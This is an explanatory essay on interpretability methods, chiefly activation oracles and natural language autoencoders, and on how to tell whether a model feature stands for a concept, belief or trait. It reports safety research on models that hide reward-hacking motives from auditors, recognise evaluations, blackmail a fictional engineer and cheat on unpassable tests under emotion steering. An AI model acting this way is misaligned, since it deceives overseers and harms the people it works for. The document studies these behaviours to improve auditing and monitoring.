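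To test an oracle, researchers fine-tune copies of the target to each hint at a different secret word without ever writing it. They prompt a copy with something like "Hint me", pass its activations to the oracle and ask the oracle for the word. Torrielli and colleagues ran this test with 20 words and four oracles, which named the right word in 17 to 65% of samples. Guessing at random among the 20 words would be right 5% of the time, so the oracles were getting some information about the word from the activations. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the target, but only 6% with activations from halfway.

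Wrong answers look like right ones, so users need to know how far to trust each answer. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal for any of the four. In two samples from a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle rated both a right answer and a wrong one at 100%. Torrielli and colleagues also asked each question twenty times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. That share was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

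Repeated sampling produced the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. When the researchers had the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words directly, results improved further, and accuracy for some oracles more than doubled. But direct scoring requires a list of candidates, and an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal rarely has a complete list of possible goals. The calibration results also may not hold for longer descriptions, because agreement is harder to count between sentences than between single words.

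The question can also influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question shifted evaluation scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. If researchers ask whether a model takes the user to be Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" based on the question alone.

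### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, wanted to produce descriptions without using questions or known answers. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text.

1. The target processes a passage, and researchers record its activation at one layer and one token. They rescale it to length one and call it h.
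2. The verbaliser receives h in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an estimate, ĥ. It never sees h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training on its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. For the open models, the verbaliser generates several descriptions of the same activation. Each description receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction from the description, and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely.

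This reward does not require readable English. In early experiments, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and summarises what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when the text stops. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. During later training, a penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start.

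The warm start keeps the descriptions readable, but it also means the verbaliser learned to describe a model's processing from another model's guesses. Claude made those guesses from the text, without access to any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

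Here h̄ is the average activation. If the squared distance from the average is typically 0.5 and the reconstruction's squared error is typically 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE would be 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

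A good reconstruction score shows that the text carries information about the activation. To test whether the target model uses what the text describes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme.

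The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then added this direction to the target's activation at the end of the line, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some results were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fully replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

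The edit contained the word "mouse", so Δ might just make that word more likely wherever it is added. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers much more common, while steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not name any number the model might choose, so it is less likely that steering worked by promoting a particular word.

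Šekrst and Geld suggest, more modestly, that the added direction acts like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward in the formula, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

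### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark tests whether these descriptions help someone who does not know what to look for. Its target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, the model adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

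The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and use tools. It won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

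When the auditor succeeded, it typically prompted the target to show one of its habits, applied the NLA to the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them, so the NLA added information that the labelled features lacked. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA did not help it find significantly more of the individual habits. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the NLA did not help further.

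### What the verbaliser already knows

The verbaliser that produced the auditing result began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study. When it named the study, that information might have come from the activation, or the activation might have contained only a hint that the verbaliser completed using its own knowledge. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Millicent Li and colleagues which found that descriptions of activations can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge.

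Memory alone does not easily explain the result, because the descriptions varied with the layer. The NLA that mentioned reward models was trained on a layer just before the middle of the target model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific habits but not reward models. This difference would be surprising if the verbaliser were repeating what it had learned from the documents regardless of the activation. A cleaner test would start the verbaliser from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not trained on the documents.

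An auditor wants to discover what the model knows, so it may not matter much whether a detail came from the activation or the verbaliser. It matters more to someone who wants to describe a particular activation. If an activation represents only "a Korean king" and the verbaliser adds the king's name, the description includes a detail that the activation doesn't represent. SAEs and linear probes have less room for this error because they apply simple arithmetic to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a particular phrase.

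### A false sentence that reconstructs perfectly

Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction as evidence that a description is true, because reconstruction shows only that the text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that its claims about the activation's role in the network are true. In their example, a description says that a state fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to recover the activation, the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

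Suppose, for example, that a customer-service network has only two states at some layer, and that they are equally common. The state is (1, 0) after a message about a refund and (0, 1) after a message about a delivery. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each state is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. Suppose also that (1, 0) causes the network to approve the refund.

The verbaliser describes (1, 0) as "The customer wants a refund, and the model is about to refuse". The reconstructor has learned to output (1, 0) when a description contains "refund" and (0, 1) when it contains "delivery". The reconstruction error is therefore zero and the FVE is 1 − 0/0.5 = 1, even though the network is about to approve the refund.

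The whole description can also be false. The verbaliser could write "delivery" for every refund message and "refund" for every delivery message, and the reconstructor could still reconstruct the activations if it had learned to swap the two words back.

| Description of (1, 0) | Reconstruction | FVE | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer wants a refund, and the model is about to approve | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
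| The customer wants a refund, and the model is about to refuse | (1, 0) | 1 | Only the first half |
| The customer is asking about a delivery (words swapped throughout) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

Researchers could test the claim that the model is about to refuse by putting the network into the state (1, 0) while it handles a question about a delivery. The model would approve a refund, which would show that the claim is false.

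Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of the third case. If someone rewrites every description by a consistent rule and the reconstructor first reverses that rule, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the words at face value reads different claims. So no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn.

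Real NLAs are unlikely to swap the meanings of everyday words wholesale, because the warm start and the penalty keep their descriptions close to ordinary usage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. These tests would not detect swapped meanings, though, because a reconstructor that takes "delivery" to mean "refund" would still do so after translation.

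Evidence from trained NLAs also suggests that descriptions can reconstruct activations well without being accurate. Lek and colleagues report that Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained NLAs from different warm starts, and that these NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well although their descriptions differed in plausibility. Denamganaï cites an extreme case in which an NLA that began with implausible claims scored nearly as well as the standard one, even though judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

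Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether reconstruction favours true claims by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims about the input increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show reliably whether an individual claim was true. Deleting false claims related to the passage increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that words help reconstruction by pointing to the right region of activation space, whether or not they are true. On this reading, true claims do better because they usually point closest. The experiment covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing.

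### How often the descriptions are wrong

Claims about the input are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about it at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues measured these errors in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash split each description into claims and check each claim against the target's input. A second test measured how informative the descriptions were by giving the judge only the description and having it pick the passage's real continuation from ten options.

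| Target model | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support | Real continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The first measure is strict because it counts claims the text doesn't support as well as claims it contradicts. Even so, these descriptions identify the passage very well but get most of their details wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text gives someone's real name, but it named "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

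When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, false claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. In the Claude models, the rate stayed flat. Differences in the models and scoring methods may explain this. Neither result suggests that longer training will fix the problem.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement, as Lek and colleagues show with four equally common activations of length one, pointing north, south, east and west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, so it does not help the reconstructor choose a single direction. If the reconstructor guesses east, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. With no description at all, the average error is also 2. In general, if μ is the average of the activations that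 fit a description, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

so a description earns credit only for changing that average.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the description "east or west" is now enough to infer that the original points east, so training rewards the verbaliser for writing it. On three open models, 61 to 73% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84% under the original method, and the descriptions were about as informative.

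Denamganaï measured how much these errors matter to a reader. For each of about 95 conversations, a program wrote a short true account and several rivals with one or two details changed. A language model then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. A score of 0% means the ranking was no better than one made with a description of a different conversation, and 100% means it was perfect. The language model scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92 to 100% when it had the transcript. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to. An activation oracle scored 19% on the ranking task.

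Descriptions can also omit important causes of a model's output. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. So a description that omits a cause is poor evidence that the cause was absent.

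### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is correct, and they advise readers to look for recurring themes, distrust specific details and confirm important findings by other means. Their own checks support this advice. In one, the verbaliser falsely stated that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad claims about a passage's subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones.

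Recurrence is not fully independent evidence, because the same verbaliser reads every token and neighbouring activations may lead it to the same mistake. Confirmation by other methods is stronger evidence. Two of the paper's cases show how such confirmation works.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the user's only obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from replying in Russian. From the descriptions and this test, the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They could check this hypothesis without relying on the descriptions, and they later found such examples.

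In the other case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They could not have concluded this from the mention of deception without considering where it appeared.

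Šekrst and Geld think the advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can check claims about rhymes and sums by experiment, but they often have no independent record of the truth about a model's hidden goal or its suspicion that it is being tested. The misaligned model in the auditing benchmark is an exception because its makers know what they trained into it. I think the objection is right that researchers often can't be certain about such claims, but it is too pessimistic about testing them. A claim about a hidden goal still implies that the model will behave differently if someone changes the relevant state, and researchers can look for that difference.

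Their own proposals rely on this. They recommend reporting the words that identify an activation separately from the words that describe its role, and marking claims about its role as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. NLAs make part of this test easy, because researchers can edit one clause and run both versions through the reconstructor. In the customer-service example, changing "refuse" to "approve" would leave the reconstruction unchanged, so the perfect score is not evidence for either word. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

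### Use in monitoring

These checks require a lot of computation, which limits how widely anyone can apply them. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. Anthropic also says this rules out large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey gives this trend as one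 reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety soon.

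## Deciding whether a feature stands for a concept, a belief or a trait

Suppose a monitoring tool shows that a feature labelled "sycophancy" is active while a model talks to a user. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. The model might be processing the concept of flattery because the user is writing an essay about courtiers. It might represent that the user is flattering it, or have the goal of flattering the user. Or it might be flattering the user without representing flattery.

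Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a feature labelled "sycophancy", from the same dictionary as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a model could be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, much as people can be snobs without ever having thought about snobbery. In that case, the label describes a trait of the model, and what the feature represents remains an open question.

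### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A concept, such as "cat" or "election", is not true or false by itself. On one standard view, concepts combine into propositions, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", which are true or false. An attitude is the stance a system takes towards a proposition. One person may believe that there has been an earthquake, another may want that to be true, and a third may suppose it is true in order to work out what would follow. All three have attitudes to the same proposition, but they will behave differently.

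A list of active features may not show which proposition a model is representing or what attitude the model takes towards it. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers establish that it is "Kill humans", they still don't know whether this is the model's goal or a line in a story it is summarising.

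To recover a proposition, researchers must work out how its concepts combine. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that does this for simple facts. One probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third matches each name with its country, giving "Greg lives in Italy" rather than just "Greg" and "Italy". This works because the activations for two items that belong together share values in one part of the activation space. But researchers must choose the kinds of fact in advance.

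An SAE requires no such choice. Chalmers allows that some of its features may represent whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or attitudes, such as uncertainty. But an SAE could not have a separate feature for every proposition, because there is no limit to how many a model can express.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of both that does not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, and both facts help explain why it turns on the heating. Researchers can look for similar belief-like and goal-like states in a model without deciding whether it is conscious.

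### Four ways to test the sycophancy label

If the feature represents the concept of sycophancy, it should activate wherever flattery is the topic, such as in a dictionary definition, a scene from *King Lear* or a complaint about a colleague's flattery, whether or not the model is flattering anyone. Amplifying the feature should make the model bring up flattery, but need not make it flatter the user.

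To test whether something represents a proposition, researchers need sentences that use the same concepts to state different facts. "Anna flattered Ben, and Clara told him the truth" and "Clara flattered Ben, and Anna told him the truth" contain the same words. A state that represents Anna as a flatterer should differ between the two, while a feature for the concept of flattery should respond about equally to both.

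A goal can be identified by how behaviour changes with beliefs. Chalmers's rough principle is that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a user submits an excellent essay and insists that it is terrible. A model with the goal of telling users what they want to hear should agree, whereas a model with only a habit of praising people should praise the essay. If suppressing the feature stops both this false criticism and false praise for users who want to be praised, the feature probably contributes to the goal.

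The evidence that a model has a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, is how it behaves across many conversations. A feature may help produce this trait by making words of praise more likely, and researchers can test this by changing the feature's activation. But many features may contribute to a trait, and none of them has to represent it. To support the label "trait, not concept", researchers would also have to show that the feature stays inactive when the model discusses other people's flattery.

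### What a belief-like state must do

Philosophers have worked out the criteria for belief in more detail. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out four requirements that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for calling a model's internal state a belief:

1. Accuracy: the state should usually be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
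2. Coherence: the model's beliefs should fit together. If it represents a statement as true, it should represent the negation as false.
3. Uniformity: the state should work in the same way across subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
4. Use: the state should guide what the model does.

As Williams and colleagues note, Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a state can meet these requirements to different degrees and so be more or less belief-like.

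The "truth direction" that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 is a good test case. It is a direction in the activation space of sufficiently large language models that separates true statements from false ones. An earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell had appeared to do this too, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark designed new datasets partly to address this problem.

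Their direction does well on accuracy and uniformity, since it separates true from false statements and carries over to other datasets. But Friedman and Duede point out that labels such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would fit nearly the same statements. To rule these out, researchers would need statements that experts were wrong about but that the model had enough information to classify correctly.

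Coherence is less certain. Later work by Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A direction that mixed the two could treat a sentence and its negation inconsistently. Researchers should also check whether changing one belief changes the others that follow from it. Chalmers describes a study in which Meng and colleagues altered the weights of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The experiment shows that an edit can change some related answers and not others, though it did not involve the truth direction.

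Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use the information by changing the activations, which made models treat true statements as false and false ones as true. This is better evidence of use than a probe alone could provide, but according to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence on use unclear. Judging statements true or false is also a narrow kind of use. A model that believes a bridge is closed, for instance, should also recommend a different route.

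Even a state that meets all four requirements might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that models merely accept statements, treating them as good enough to act on. An engineer may act as though a bridge is unsafe until someone inspects it, without believing that it is. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, unlike belief, which should depend on the evidence. Researchers could therefore test a state by making mistakes more serious while keeping the evidence the same. If the state changes, it is more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference, and say that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project.

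### Does the model believe that someone is testing it?

The same questions arise about "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript they present, the model declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

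To measure this more widely, the researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as aware if a grader model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being in a test.

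Nobody can observe directly what the model believes, so the researchers ran three checks:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions.
- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell as expected. The direction they used was the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and those for a matched control prompt.
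- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question with four lettered options became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The researchers concluded that NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and do not claim that a score of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. This was probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right next to the model's remarks about a test did not produce descriptions that mentioned testing.

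Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but they argue that it need not be a belief about testing. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts, or the format of benchmark questions, would change in the same way in all three checks.

The objection is strongest against the first and third checks, because evaluations differ from real use in style and the rewriting changed the style on purpose. It is weaker against the steering check if the control prompt was similar in style. But the steering direction could represent the concept of testing without representing the proposition that this conversation is a test. The NLA measure sometimes responds to the concept alone, since both coding sessions it flagged were conversations about designing evaluations.

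A better test would vary the style of the prompt independently of whether the conversation is a test. Researchers could write the chemistry question in both styles and begin each version with one of two sentences:

- "The last conversation was a real request, but this one is a test."
- "The last conversation was a test, but this one is a real request."

Both sentences mention testing and use the same words, so only the proposition differs. The possible labels then predict different results.

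| Style of question | Which conversation is the test? | If the state represents "this is a test" | If it represents artificial style | If it represents the concept of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | This one | High | High | High |
| Exam | The last one | Low | High | High |
| Casual | This one | High | Low | High |
| Casual | The last one | Low | Low | High |

Even if the results matched the third column, the state might represent what the prompt claims rather than what the model believes. To test this, researchers could put the sentence either in the developer's instructions or in a message from a user who has already told several obvious lies. If the state represents a belief, it should depend on how trustworthy the source is.

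The last step is to test whether the feature affects the model's choices as a belief would. Researchers would find a choice that the model makes differently when it has good reason to think it is being tested. They would then subtract the activations for one of the two sentences from those for the other, keeping the style the same, and add the difference to a casual prompt that doesn't mention testing. If the model changed its choice as expected, the result would support the label "belief that this is a test" much more strongly than the existing checks do.

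An intervention is especially important in scenarios like the blackmail test, where the model's best evidence that it is being tested is that the story looks artificial. A model that represents the story as contrived will often conclude that it is being tested, so the two states will usually occur together.

### Emotion labels

SAE researchers find features first and then label them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and looked for a direction matching each one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

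For each emotion word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For "desperate", for example, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes affected the results.

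This calculation produces a direction for any word, whether or not the model has a corresponding concept, so the label needs testing on other text. In a large collection of documents, each direction was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also tested a message in which a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg made the "terrified" direction more active in later layers, so it was responding to the danger of the situation rather than the emotion the user expressed.

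The model uses the same "desperate" direction for users and for characters in stories, so activity in that direction doesn't show that the model, or the assistant character it plays, is desperate. The activity of emotion directions mostly reflects the emotion relevant to the current or next few words. To look for a lasting record of each speaker's emotional state, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or did not mention an emotion. The probe worked well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. If the model does keep a lasting record, it is in a form that this kind of probe can't find.

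Changing the activity of these directions had large effects on behaviour. The researchers ran a variant of the blackmail test on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. The table shows how often the early version blackmailed someone in one scenario. Each change was 5% of the typical length of the model's activations.

| Change | Blackmail rate |
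|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less common, so a generally good or bad mood does not explain the results. The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they strongly suppressed "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly amplified it.

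These results show that the direction affects behaviour, but a slightly different label might fit just as well. The "desperate" direction also became more active when the model noticed during a long coding session that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The label "under pressure to reach a goal" would fit that case too, and would predict more blackmail and cheating. To tell which label fits better, researchers could compare the direction's activity on stories about people who stay composed under severe pressure with its activity on stories about people who despair when nothing is left to achieve.

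The study is also relevant to the sycophancy example. Amplifying "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the claim. With "loving" amplified, it called the paintings a "profound gift". Amplifying a direction for something other than sycophancy can therefore increase sycophantic behaviour. The concept of sycophancy may also have played a part, since the study does not establish that it was inactive.

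Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave as a person with those emotions might. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything, and that its mechanisms may be quite different from a human brain's. They also do not claim that emotion concepts are the only cause of the blackmail or the cheating. They compare the model to an author writing a character. A novelist can use an understanding of despair to decide what a character does next without feeling despair, so evidence that the concept affects the model's choices does not settle whether the model has feelings.

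### Whether labels must start from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers should study a model's behaviour before they look inside it for beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that a label such as "belief" implies a pattern of behaviour across many situations, so researchers have to study that behaviour before they can tell whether the label fits an internal state. They borrow an analogy from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists first see what birds do with their wings, and can then ask how feathers help.

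Some researchers propose varying the model's instructions, tools and conversation history, and observing what it does. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as what kind of cutlery to use. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their answers and their choices had shifted significantly. A belief that researchers find at the start of a conversation may therefore be gone by the end.

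Friedman and Duede also apply their argument to intentions. Iwan Williams examined the states that help models plan the last word of a rhyming line. These states can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, but a rhyme the model has not chosen can still influence the line. Williams took this influence as evidence that the states lack the commitment of human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, which can affect how they carry out plan A. They doubt that researchers can tell the difference by studying the state in isolation.

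The usual reply is that behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it because, as Williams and colleagues explain, different algorithms can give the same output. One model might refuse to blackmail Kyle because it objects to blackmail, and another because it suspects a test. Friedman and Duede could answer that the two models would behave differently in a scenario they did not recognise as a test. But researchers would then need to know whether the models had recognised it as one, and a model that does not state its suspicions gives them little behavioural evidence.

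In the emotion study, when the researchers amplified "desperate" in one programming task, the model cheated more, but its writing showed no clear signs of desperation. Someone who saw only the transcripts could not have told desperation from carelessness.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Friedman and Duede accept that studying a model's internals can produce important results, and deny only that it gives a full explanation, or even the largest part of one. Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers to make more use of behaviour, especially in unusual cases and when models fail, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. The excellent essay that its writer calls terrible is one such unusual case. The model's response helps distinguish a goal of pleasing users from a habit of praise, but researchers still have to change the "sycophancy"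 feature to find out whether it contributes to either.

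## Describing features for which no word exists

"Paris", "sycophancy" and "desperate" were ordinary words before anyone used them to label a feature. Other features may represent something that has no such word, for one of three reasons:

- Existing words cover the content, but only at length. An accurate label for Templeton and colleagues' "transit infrastructure" feature would have to mention wormholes and through-holes as well as trains.
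- People could learn the content but have never named it. A chess program might group positions in a way that no player has noticed, but that a strong player could pick up from examples.
- People could not grasp the content, however long they studied it.

A longer label is enough to describe the transit feature, but someone would have to teach players the new chess concept. Researchers might be able to predict when a feature fires, for example with another network, even if people cannot grasp the concept it represents at all.

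### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that AI systems could have "alien" contents, which humans lack. They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger. A data-mining system sifts medical records, weather reports and traffic data and identifies a crucial factor, pointing to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that no combination of existing words picks it out.

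People would at least know that the system was sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from examples. In Cappelen and Dever's other, harder example, a map-making system that can redesign its own methods might combine distances, dates and political relations in a single set of symbols, until nobody recognised the results as maps. Even when a system's output is in plain English, such as "Lucie is high risk", the words might not mean what they mean to people.

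They also claim that an AI system's states may get their content in a different way than human mental states do. For instance, the meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend partly on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied some of GPT-3's training text, extracts and stores pages.

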